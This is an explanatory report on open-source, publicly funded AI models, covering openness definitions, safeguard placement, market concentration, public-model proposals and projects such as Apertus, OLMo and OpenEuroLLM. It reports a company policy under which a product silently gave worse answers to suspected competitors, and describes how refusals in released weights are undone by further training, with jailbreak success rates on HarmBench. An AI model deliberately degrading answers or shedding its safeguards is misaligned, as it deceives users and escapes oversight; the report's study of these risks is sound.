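# Open-source AI in the public interest: whether it can be built safely, and how commercial competition bears on it

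## What "open" and "public" mean for an AI model

Open-source AI in the public interest is the proposal that public bodies or nonprofit organisations should build advanced AI models and publish them for anyone to use, study and change. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. A few companies own most of the leading models. Advocates of public AI argue that this gives those companies too much say over a technology everyone may come to depend on. Sceptics point out that a published model also reaches people who would misuse it, and that nobody can recall it. The argument depends on the words "open" and "public", which people often confuse.

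### Weights, and how a model gets them

A language model has two parts. The architecture is the plan of a long calculation, and the weights are the numbers used in it. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

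The weights start out as random numbers, and training makes them useful. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer collects a very large body of text, cleans it, filters out poor-quality material and cuts the rest into short pieces called tokens. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason as this is repeated an enormous number of times. Most of the money is also spent on pretraining. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes runs that occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

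Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this in post-training. They first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people or another AI system judge the model's answers and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. Post-training also shapes how the model behaves toward users, including its tendency to refuse some requests.

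The two phases differ greatly in cost, and much of the later argument about safety depends on that difference. Someone who downloads a finished model gets the result of the expensive phase for free and can redo the cheaper phase as they like. Sieker and colleagues report that users shared more than 500 derivative versions of DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. Most of these were compressed copies, but the American company Perplexity published a version that it had "un-censored".

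After post-training, somebody has to run the model for its users. Engineers call this inference, and unlike copying software, it costs money every time. A developer can put the model inside its own app, or host it behind an interface that other programs use to send requests and receive replies.

### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can apply safeguards to the training data, the weights, or the system around the model. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, such as detailed laboratory work on dangerous viruses, so that the model never learns it. Post-training can adjust the weights to teach the model to refuse. Around the model, the developer can add filters that screen each request and each answer, and can check who holds an account and what they do with it.

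Companies that host their own models usually combine these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a typical system as a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Companies use several layers because each one lets some attacks through. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that in tests, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

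A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its data and weights. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many existing safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release, and that publishing the weights removes this control.

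Outsiders cannot easily judge how much developers do in the two places that remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of ten models released in 2025 by the open developers with the most downloads. Data curation was the most commonly reported safeguard, but the documentation for only six of the ten models mentioned it. Alibaba and Google described it in one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it its own section for Granite 3.3. Some of the descriptions concerned safety examples added late in training, which may be easier to undo than filtering of the pretraining text. Developers may do more than they document, so the count is only indirect evidence of what they do.

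### From closed to fully open

The closed model is at one end of the range. Users can reach it only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, is a current example. Its users never hold the weights, so they have access only as long as others permit it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, were soon discussing a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners".

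An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed, but it has published an open-weight family called gpt-oss. It did not publish the text it trained them on. Tse and colleagues observe that most of the leading models casually called "open source" also come without their training data or the full means of training them. Developers of fully open models release the weights, training data, training code and documentation. The best-known fully open model is OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

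Where "open source" begins on this range is a matter of dispute. In ordinary software the term has had a settled meaning for decades, and the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that meaning, has extended it to AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply three things:

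- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires a full description of the training data but not the data itself, and this requirement drew the most argument. Critics hold that without full access to the training data, nobody can properly reproduce a model or check it for hidden faults. The organisation replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, that the law often lets a developer train on material it may not share, with medical records the clearest example. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the small part of the world's data that anyone may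 copy. This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for a company that trained on the public web and would rather not say what it took, though such a company would still have to describe its sources fully.

Before the Open Source Initiative released the definition, volunteers tested existing models against it. OLMo, Google's T5 and Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The definition has no safety requirement, and the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue.

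The Linux Foundation, another nonprofit that supports open software, has a more detailed classification. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components of a model and groups them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must add |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data |
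| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, and weights saved at intermediate points |

The two schemes differ. A developer can reach Class III without publishing its training code, which the Open Source AI Definition requires. A hospital model with private training data could satisfy the definition and still miss Class I, which requires the datasets. In *The Model Openness Framework*, a component counts only if it carries an open licence, and the classes measure how complete a release is. They are therefore not quite the sliding scale that Tse and colleagues take them to be.

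Licences cause further confusion, because a company can let everyone download its weights and still forbid some uses. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 proposed a shared vocabulary. They reserve "Open Weights" for models under an open-source licence and call the restricted kind "Weights Available". Two categories are more open than these: "Open Source AI", for which a developer may hold back data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and "Open Source AI with Open Data". The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the text, says the criteria for open-source AI broadly follow its own but allow a narrower exception for data. The vocabulary is not binding, and most writers still use "open-weight" for any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. That broader sense suits questions of risk better, because a licence is unlikely to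 stop someone who means to misuse a model.

### What makes a model public

A model's openness is separate from its publicness, which concerns who pays for it, who makes decisions about it and who may use it. Tan and colleagues describe public AI in much the same terms. They call for public money, including money to run models after training; access that extends beyond the big companies; and governance by institutions that answer to the public, including universities and nonprofits as well as governments. They argue that published weights on their own are "inert" because most people lack the computers and skill to use them.

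Advocates of public AI disagree about who should control it. Sieker and colleagues compare three earlier proposals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American university centre, wants government to fund, own and operate the whole chain from computers to models. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wants an ecosystem that neither companies nor governments can control alone. The Public AI Network regards direct public ownership as one option among several.

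One proposed answer is a "gradient of publicness", which places AI projects on six levels, with the sixth the most public. It is based on three characteristics: public attributes, such as openness and ease of access; public functions, which are the purposes a system serves, such as education or research; and public control, which covers funding, ownership and democratic oversight.

| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
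|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company shares a component | PyTorch, software for building models, which Meta released | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Company runs shared infrastructure | Hugging Face, a site for exchanging models and data | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing | The EU's AI Factories, supercomputers for research and start-ups | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
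| 4. Public provision of a component | Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Full public system on company computers | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low for computing |
| 6. Full public system | Alia, a Spanish language model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The ratings are more useful than the levels, since a single scale hides reversals. Control is rated lower at level 5 than at level 4, because the Allen Institute trained OLMo on Google's machines. Openness becomes doubtful at level 3, where the public pays for supercomputers but may not decide who gets to use them. Even projects at the top level may fall short. Sieker and colleagues concede that few projects, if any, fully meet their definition, partly because chipmaking is a near-monopoly.

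A model can be open without being public. Nvidia, the chip company, plans to publish future models in its Nemotron family under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation (2026) designed for AI models. Anyone will be able to download, change and redistribute them, but Nvidia pays for the models, chooses what they are for and can stop whenever it likes. Sieker and colleagues similarly rate the publicness of models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek as limited, although the weights are available. Most of the open models that people use are of this type. Tan and colleagues found that in late May 2025 one version of Meta's Llama had about six million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo 2.

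A model can also be publicly funded and run without being open. Suppose that a health ministry trains a model on patient records, runs it on state computers for its own doctors and never releases the weights. Taxpayers fund the model, a minister answers for it in parliament, and few would dispute its purpose, yet no outsider can inspect or adapt it. The Vanderbilt plan, which is partly concerned with national defence, leaves room for such systems. They may not count as "public AI", however, because the term usually implies open access as well as public purpose and accountable governance, and the ministry's model would meet only the last two criteria.

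Advocates of open public AI want all of this in one model, which raises three questions. First, can a public body build such a model, when pretraining costs so much that even OLMo's developers had to borrow a company's computers? Second, if it can, is it safe to publish the weights without the filters and account checks that run on the developer's server? Third, if both answers are yes, can the developer's mission survive competition for staff, chips and users with firms that have far more money, when it may come to need the same kind of money itself?

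## The argument that public AI would serve people better

Advocates of public AI usually argue in four steps:

1. Commercial developers choose their products, prices, access rules and disclosures with revenue in mind.
2. A few firms control the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, and this gives them power over everyone who depends on those models.
3. Published weights do not remove that power, because few people can afford to run, adapt and oversee a large model.
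4. Public institutions should therefore guarantee at least one fully open model near the frontier.

The last step is a recommendation. Someone could accept everything before it and still prefer regulation or subsidies to a public model.

### Revenue and the choices developers make

In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) blame business strategy for many of the harms that people attribute to AI. They think a developer with different incentives could train on properly licensed text, stop scaling its model at a size that balances cost and usefulness, and sell access at cost, as a water utility does.

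An incident at Anthropic gives this argument some support. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes a policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. The obvious motive for such a policy is to protect sales, but a company might also fear that a rival would copy its model and leave out the safeguards. The reversal shows that criticism can restrain a company when people know what it is doing.

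Revenue also affects which customers a developer serves well. Tan and colleagues point out that Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages. Sieker and colleagues describe Singapore's SEA-LION models, which cover Burmese, Khmer, Lao and other languages that the global companies have neglected.

Developers also have no legal duty to reveal the training choices that shape a model's character, according to AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*. A 2025 guest essay in the same magazine, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, notes that Meta cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether caution or commercial interest weighs more in such a decision.

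Most customers may still get a good deal. Companies have made capable models cheap or free and improve them quickly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a company can withdraw such offers at any time. The complaint about revenue is most convincing where customers cannot see what a company is doing, or where they are too few to matter to it. It is weaker on price and quality in large markets, where a company has to please customers to earn money.

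### How much power a few firms have

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Sieker and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had 90 percent of the market for advanced logic chips in 2024, and that the three big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, provided about two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

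High fixed costs explain part of this concentration. A developer pays for training once, however many users it has. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million users has to recover $10 from each, while one with 5 million has to recover $200. The bigger company can charge less and still have more to spend on its next model. Abecassis and colleagues think this pushes the market toward a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, assuming costs keep growing 2.4-fold each year.

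Some of the best evidence against lasting concentration comes from two advocates of public AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that leading models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. They add that the best models behave much alike, which holds prices down, and that open and Chinese competitors a few months behind give their models away. Sieker and colleagues similarly conclude from DeepSeek that a company with most of the computers does not necessarily keep its lead in models, because another developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.

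Firms at the frontier may therefore have less power over prices than their size suggests, but their power over access is harder to dismiss. Konwinski complains that scientists increasingly have to join one of a handful of secretive companies to work on the most capable systems. Whole countries can also depend on these companies for access, which leaves them exposed to political as well as commercial decisions. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and those users had no copy of the weights to fall back on.

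### Why free weights are not enough

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the provider cannot easily exclude people. Published model weights fit this definition well, but the computing power needed to run them does not.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a medical model and 120 hospitals want to use it. They can all download identical copies of the weights, but to run the model each hospital needs a machine with eight specialised chips all year round, or about 70,000 chip-hours. In *Airbus for AI*, a proposal for an international public laboratory, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) budget about $150,000 for 100,000 chip-hours, or $1.50 an hour. At that price each hospital would pay about $105,000 a year. Sanders and Schneier assume commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour, which would raise the annual cost to between $420,000 and $700,000.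 A small hospital that gains $500,000 a year from the model would come out ahead at $1.50 an hour but lose money at $10, even though the weights are free. A machine that one hospital keeps fully busy also cannot serve another.

Tan and colleagues compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that, in practice, only people who can pay for a guide benefit from them. Running the model is also only part of the cost. Companies often keep private the post-training data and tools that turn a base model into a useful assistant. They also learn from what their users ask, while questions put to an open model are scattered among many hosts.

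The argument is weaker for small models, which people can run on a laptop or phone. Commercial hosts also run larger open models for a fee. Tan and colleagues object that these hosts may shut down or change their terms, and that some licences, including the one for Meta's Llama, can be revoked. Still, a customer who loses one host can usually take the same weights to another, which no customer of a closed model can do. But open weights do not guarantee service to people who cannot pay, or make anyone responsible for maintaining the model.

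### A public model near the frontier

The hospital example also shows why a market might produce too few open models. Suppose the medical model costs $100 million to train and stays useful for one year. Leaving aside the cost of machines, 60 large hospitals would each gain $2 million from it, and 60 small ones would each gain $500,000. The total gain is $150 million, so the model is worth building.

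A developer that gives the weights away cannot recover the $100 million cost of the model. If it keeps them and charges every hospital $500,000, it earns only $60 million. If it charges $2 million, it earns $120 million from the large hospitals and makes a profit. The small hospitals then go without benefits worth $30 million, although extra copies of the weights would have cost nothing. A public body could pay the $100 million and let everyone have the model.

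Tan, Jackson and colleagues make this argument for frontier models in general. However, the example assumes a single price, while in practice companies offer discounts. It also assumes that the public body knows which model is worth building, but governments can misjudge demand.

Sieker and colleagues conclude that governments should create at least one "capstone model", which would be permanently open, democratically governed and at or near the frontier. Public money would have to pay for running it as well as training it. Other developers could then build smaller, specialised models on it. Konwinski proposes a related research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers toward ideas those companies overlook.

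Sieker and colleagues acknowledge that commercial labs could quickly make a public model obsolete, and they consider a race to build the largest model unrealistic. Yet they believe that a state-of-the-art model requires computing power comparable to a major company's. Even DeepSeek, the usual example of an efficient developer, reportedly had about 50,000 chips and infrastructure worth $1.6 billion. In an article for the OECD's AI website, they add that public AI should not aim to compete with commercial systems. A model can stay near the frontier without leading it, but the cost depends heavily on how many months behind it is allowed to fall.

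The AI Frontiers essay on precaution gives the main reason for wanting more than a good small model. If important applications come to need frontier capability, people without a comparable open model will have to rent it from a few firms. They will not be able to inspect the system for hidden faults, adapt it freely to their own work, or be sure their data stays private. Companies such as DeepSeek already publish strong models, but they hold back the training data and could stop publishing at any time. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for an end to publication as open models become more dangerous. The same agencies would presumably press a public laboratory too, so public ownership alone cannot ensure that a frontier model stays open.

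### Public options and international laboratories

Sanders and Schneier want governments to offer an "AI public option" alongside private companies' products. In American health policy, the term means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, describe a public model as a baseline that private companies would have to match or beat to win business.

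They prefer this to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They argue that a government holding shares would profit when the companies grew and would be tempted to weaken regulation and tolerate harm to workers and users. They point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

A baseline puts pressure on companies only if customers might switch to it. The pair's leading example is Apertus, Switzerland's public model, which they admit does not seriously compete with the latest commercial models on performance. It may shame companies into being more open about their data, but it gives them little reason to improve quality or cut prices. In August 2026 the pair went further and proposed that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. National laboratories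 would take over the research, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. The government would then own frontier models without having to catch up with commercial developers, but the plan depends on the companies failing first.

Few countries could afford to build a frontier model alone, so several proposals call for them to pool resources. One is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states govern through a council. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a fairly centralised version that would do its own research and work with universities and industry. If it followed CERN's example, member governments would control it. It might not release every model's weights, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a later report from the same think tank, recommends a tiered approach, with openness where the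 risks are manageable.

In their brief, Tan, Jackson and colleagues doubt that a research consortium would produce something people use, so they take Airbus as their model, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers. Each country would nominate a company or public laboratory, such as France's Mistral or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and these would form a Public AI Company. They would share the expensive pretraining, and each could then adapt and run models for its own country. The company's governance is undecided, and the options include a merger, a cooperative and a looser federation, but managers would be free to make commercial decisions. The brief treats open source as a way to win allies but warns that it is not a business model. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) states more definitely that the laboratory would make its base models freely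 available.

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would unite "bridge powers", their term for countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. Appointed managers would run the project, and member states would oversee them. The founding members would decide whether to license, host or publish the models. For illustration, the blueprint assumes they would license them, perhaps with access in proportion to each member's contribution. Such a model would be publicly owned but not open, and people outside the member countries might find it no easier to use than a commercial one.

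### Would a public model be safer?

Some advocates also argue that public AI would be safer. Konwinski holds that safety comes from correcting errors, not secrecy, as in medicine and aviation, where experts can openly challenge each other's work. Researchers anywhere could look for faults in an open model. Asawa and Gonzalez write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that private labs now decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much of the results the public sees. A public developer without shareholders would also lose no revenue if it delayed a release for more tests.

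But inspection and independent evaluation do not require published weights. As a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release, Asawa and Gonzalez suggest giving trusted researchers secure access to a model's internals, under rules that the developer does not control. They want new nonprofit institutions to do this work. Similarly, aviation accident investigators have legal powers to examine aircraft and records, while manufacturers keep many of their designs private. Publishing the weights goes further because people whom no authority would have chosen may find faults, but it also helps people who want to exploit those faults.

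The AI Frontiers essay on precaution concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but it recommends that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk. It says governments could require outside evaluations before release if necessary. The essay, from August 2025, relies partly on the judgment that the best models at the time gave malicious users negligible help. In June 2026 Asawa and Gonzalez, who also favour open science, wrote that newer models had demonstrably made people better at finding weaknesses in software. They added that nobody has a way to enforce safeguards on widely released weights. The essay's rule might therefore lead to more restrictions now than it did in 2025.

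Whether a public laboratory could delay a release depends on how it is funded. A laboratory with a secure grant could wait with little harm to itself. The Public AI Company would need customers, so a delay would hurt it much as it hurts a private firm. Even a grant-funded laboratory would have to show ministers results before the next budget, and its unreleased model would lose value every month.

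### Objections to a public model

Governments might abuse a model that they control. Somebody has to decide which sources it relies on and which values it reflects. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns in the Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that these decisions could depend on who is in power. A government that hosted the model could also read what people asked it.

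Advocates can reply that people could still use private models alongside a public one. Full openness gives stronger protection, because anyone can check the training data for a slant and run a copy outside the government's reach. Political independence would also help. Sieker and colleagues mention a proposal for a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC, and the developers of Apertus keep politicians at a distance. But Sanders and Schneier observe that this distance also denies citizens the oversight they would expect over a public water or power company. If several countries shared control, it would be harder for any one of them to censor the model, but decisions would probably take longer.

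Nighohossian also predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. He cites the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, and expects politics to decide where the data centres go. Tan and colleagues respond that governments have built advanced technology before, including GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, but none of these had to keep up with commercial rivals that released better versions every few months. Lockwood (2024) gives a closer precedent in *A critique of the call for public AI*, noting that American science agencies have worked for decades with the contractors that run national laboratories and the companies that build their computers. International projects add further delays, and Tan, Jackson and colleagues cite the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellite system as warnings. They would begin with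 a small team and two laboratories, avoid permanent national quotas, and plan in advance how to close the company if it failed.

A public laboratory at the frontier would be one more competitor, and might push other developers to move faster. Sieker and colleagues would avoid this by not competing to build the largest model. Abecassis and colleagues hope their partnership would improve standards by competing for researchers who care about responsible development. Yet they warn that a "critical window of opportunity is closing" and urge governments to act fast, which sounds like a race. The danger of speeding up other developers is greatest for projects that define success as catching up with the leading companies.

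Governments could also widen access without building a model. In the hospital example, a government could pay the developer to supply the 60 small hospitals. Extra copies cost the developer nothing, so the two sides could agree on a sum below $30 million, far less than the $100 million needed to train a new model. Regulators could separately require companies to admit independent evaluators. Tan and colleagues support regulation but reply that it does little to guarantee access. That is a fair objection to regulation alone, but subsidies do buy access, though not permanently. A contract expires, and a company can fail or obey an order to cut someone off. People who have downloaded a model's weights keep them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

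## What public and nonprofit projects have built

Public bodies and nonprofits have built several fully open language models, and people use some of them for real work. All have trailed the best commercial models of their time, and the amount of safety work behind them varies widely.

### Early open models

Volunteers built the first of these open models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of researchers and programmers on the chat service Discord, and later became a nonprofit. It trained its models on computers that companies lent it, and published the data and code along with the weights. *Apertus*, the technical report on Switzerland's public model (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), traces the growth of open language models back to GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J had 6 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 from the year before.

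BLOOM followed in 2022, with 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the workshop that built it, and the French state provided the computing power on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM covered 46 human languages when most models concentrated on English.

GPT-J and BLOOM were base models, so they had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. BigScience relied instead on a licence for BLOOM that prohibited a list of harmful uses.

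### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner in the project. The first version came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English.

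Training the larger model took several months on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 chips, for a total of about 6 million chip-hours. That would cost about $9 million at the $1.50 per chip-hour that Tan, Jackson and colleagues budget for their public laboratory, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. This is less than a fiftieth of Abecassis and colleagues' figure for the leading run of 2025.

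The Apertus team used only openly available text and was unusually strict about which text it included. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. The team applied the wishes owners had expressed by January 2025 to older collections too, so it might remove a page that had been lawfully copied in 2020. It also removed personal information and toxic text. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team used a method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training signal so that the model never learns the whole passage word for word. In tests, this worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

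The team published the model's weights, the code, the evaluation tools, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, and copies of the model saved during training.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make their model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo those refusals through further training. They left that job to whoever runs the model for users. For the same reason, the team says, it acted earlier, on the training data, by respecting owners' opt-outs, removing personal information and filtering out toxicity. None of these measures targets dangerous knowledge. An inoffensive, freely available text on how to grow a virus would pass all three, and only the kind of hazard filter that researchers have tried on other models would catch it.

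The instruction-tuned versions of Apertus refuse many harmful requests. The team tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of requests for help with weapons, crime, harassment and the like, and compared the results with those of other open models. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave harmful help, so lower is better.

| Model | Openness | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
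|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Fully open | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open-weight | 11.6 | 12.1 |

On plain requests, all three fully open models in the table did better than all three open-weight ones. On jailbreaks the two groups overlap, since Qwen3 did far better than Apertus or OLMo 2. Fully open models also don't always refuse well. SmolLM3 and Teuken, two small fully open models in the same tests, gave harmful help on about half of the plain requests. All these scores are for the models as released, before anyone had tried to remove the refusals.

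The team also tested by hand whether the released models would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, produce medical disinformation, or be useful for propaganda campaigns in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought would have justified delaying the release. Its account of this testing mentions no outside reviewers. Anyone can now report dangerous answers through a public page, but these reports can only improve the next version.

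Some early users called Apertus "unusable", according to Swissinfo's September 2026 article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* By then people had downloaded the model more than four million times, and the project knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. Singapore's SEA-LION project built a version on it because its researchers wanted to know exactly what the training data contained. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, has not yet used it for a client because its answers too often go beyond what the sources support.

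Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that it accepts images and sound, reasons better and can use outside tools. Version 2.0 is already in training on thousands of chips at Alps. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that it will be released in 2027, will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own machines, and will focus on programming, mathematics and tasks that take many steps. Apertus is weakest in these areas. A model that is stronger in them could do more harm, so the manual tests of 2025 may not be thorough enough for version 2.0.

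### OLMo and the Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, in 2014, and his company and later his estate paid for it. Ai2 released its first OLMo model in February 2024, along with the training data, the code and detailed measurements from the training run. *OLMo* (2024), the report on that model, lists safety measures among the things Ai2 hoped to add later.

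Ai2 then improved the series quickly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and reports that they are competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, December 2025) presents models of 7 and 32 billion weights and calls the best of them the strongest fully open "thinking" model to date. A thinking model works through a problem in writing before it answers. All these comparisons are with other open models, mostly small ones, so they do not show that OLMo is at the frontier.

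The HarmBench results suggest that OLMo 2 had substantial refusal training, since a base model does not usually refuse requests. But Ai2's openness limits what such training can do. The Olmo 3 release includes every stage of the model's development, so anyone who wants a version without refusals can download one from before post-training instead of removing them. The same is true of Apertus, whose base models are public. Refusals in a fully open model protect people who use the finished assistant in good faith, but do little to stop anyone else.

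Much of the outside scrutiny of OLMo happens after release. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its published materials to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, which supports the claim that openness helps people find faults. However, scrutiny at that stage cannot stop a dangerous release, because the weights are already public.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026, and Microsoft hired him for its new superintelligence team along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, an expert on models that handle images. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, money was part of the reason. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The foundation prefers applied AI to expensive work on frontier models and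 is replacing annual funding with grants for particular proposals. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit."

Ai2 still builds open models. It has a share in a $152 million project paid for by Nvidia and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. After the departures, it began using a new computing cluster that the project financed. In November 2026, Google gave it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). At the end of that month, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models for research on how models learn. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, and the largest has less than a tenth as many as the largest Olmo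 3. Ai2's recent releases thus lean toward science and small models, in line with what its funders want to pay for.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of universities and companies led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague. Its members include the German firm Aleph Alpha and the French firm LightOn. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi* puts its budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, or roughly €35 million, most of it from grants. The European Union is one of the funders.

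The consortium announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026 (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026). Prelude has nine billion weights, and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips in Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. The training text covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and computer code make up 80 percent of it.

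Prelude also shows how public projects save effort by building on other people's work. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the design closely follows Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the training data includes collections from Ai2 and Nvidia. The consortium has published the weights, intermediate versions, code, training logs and the data for the main phase of training, and is still preparing the data for the final phase. In the consortium's own tests, Prelude is among the strongest of the open models it was compared with in several languages, and broadly level in English with other fully open models of its size.

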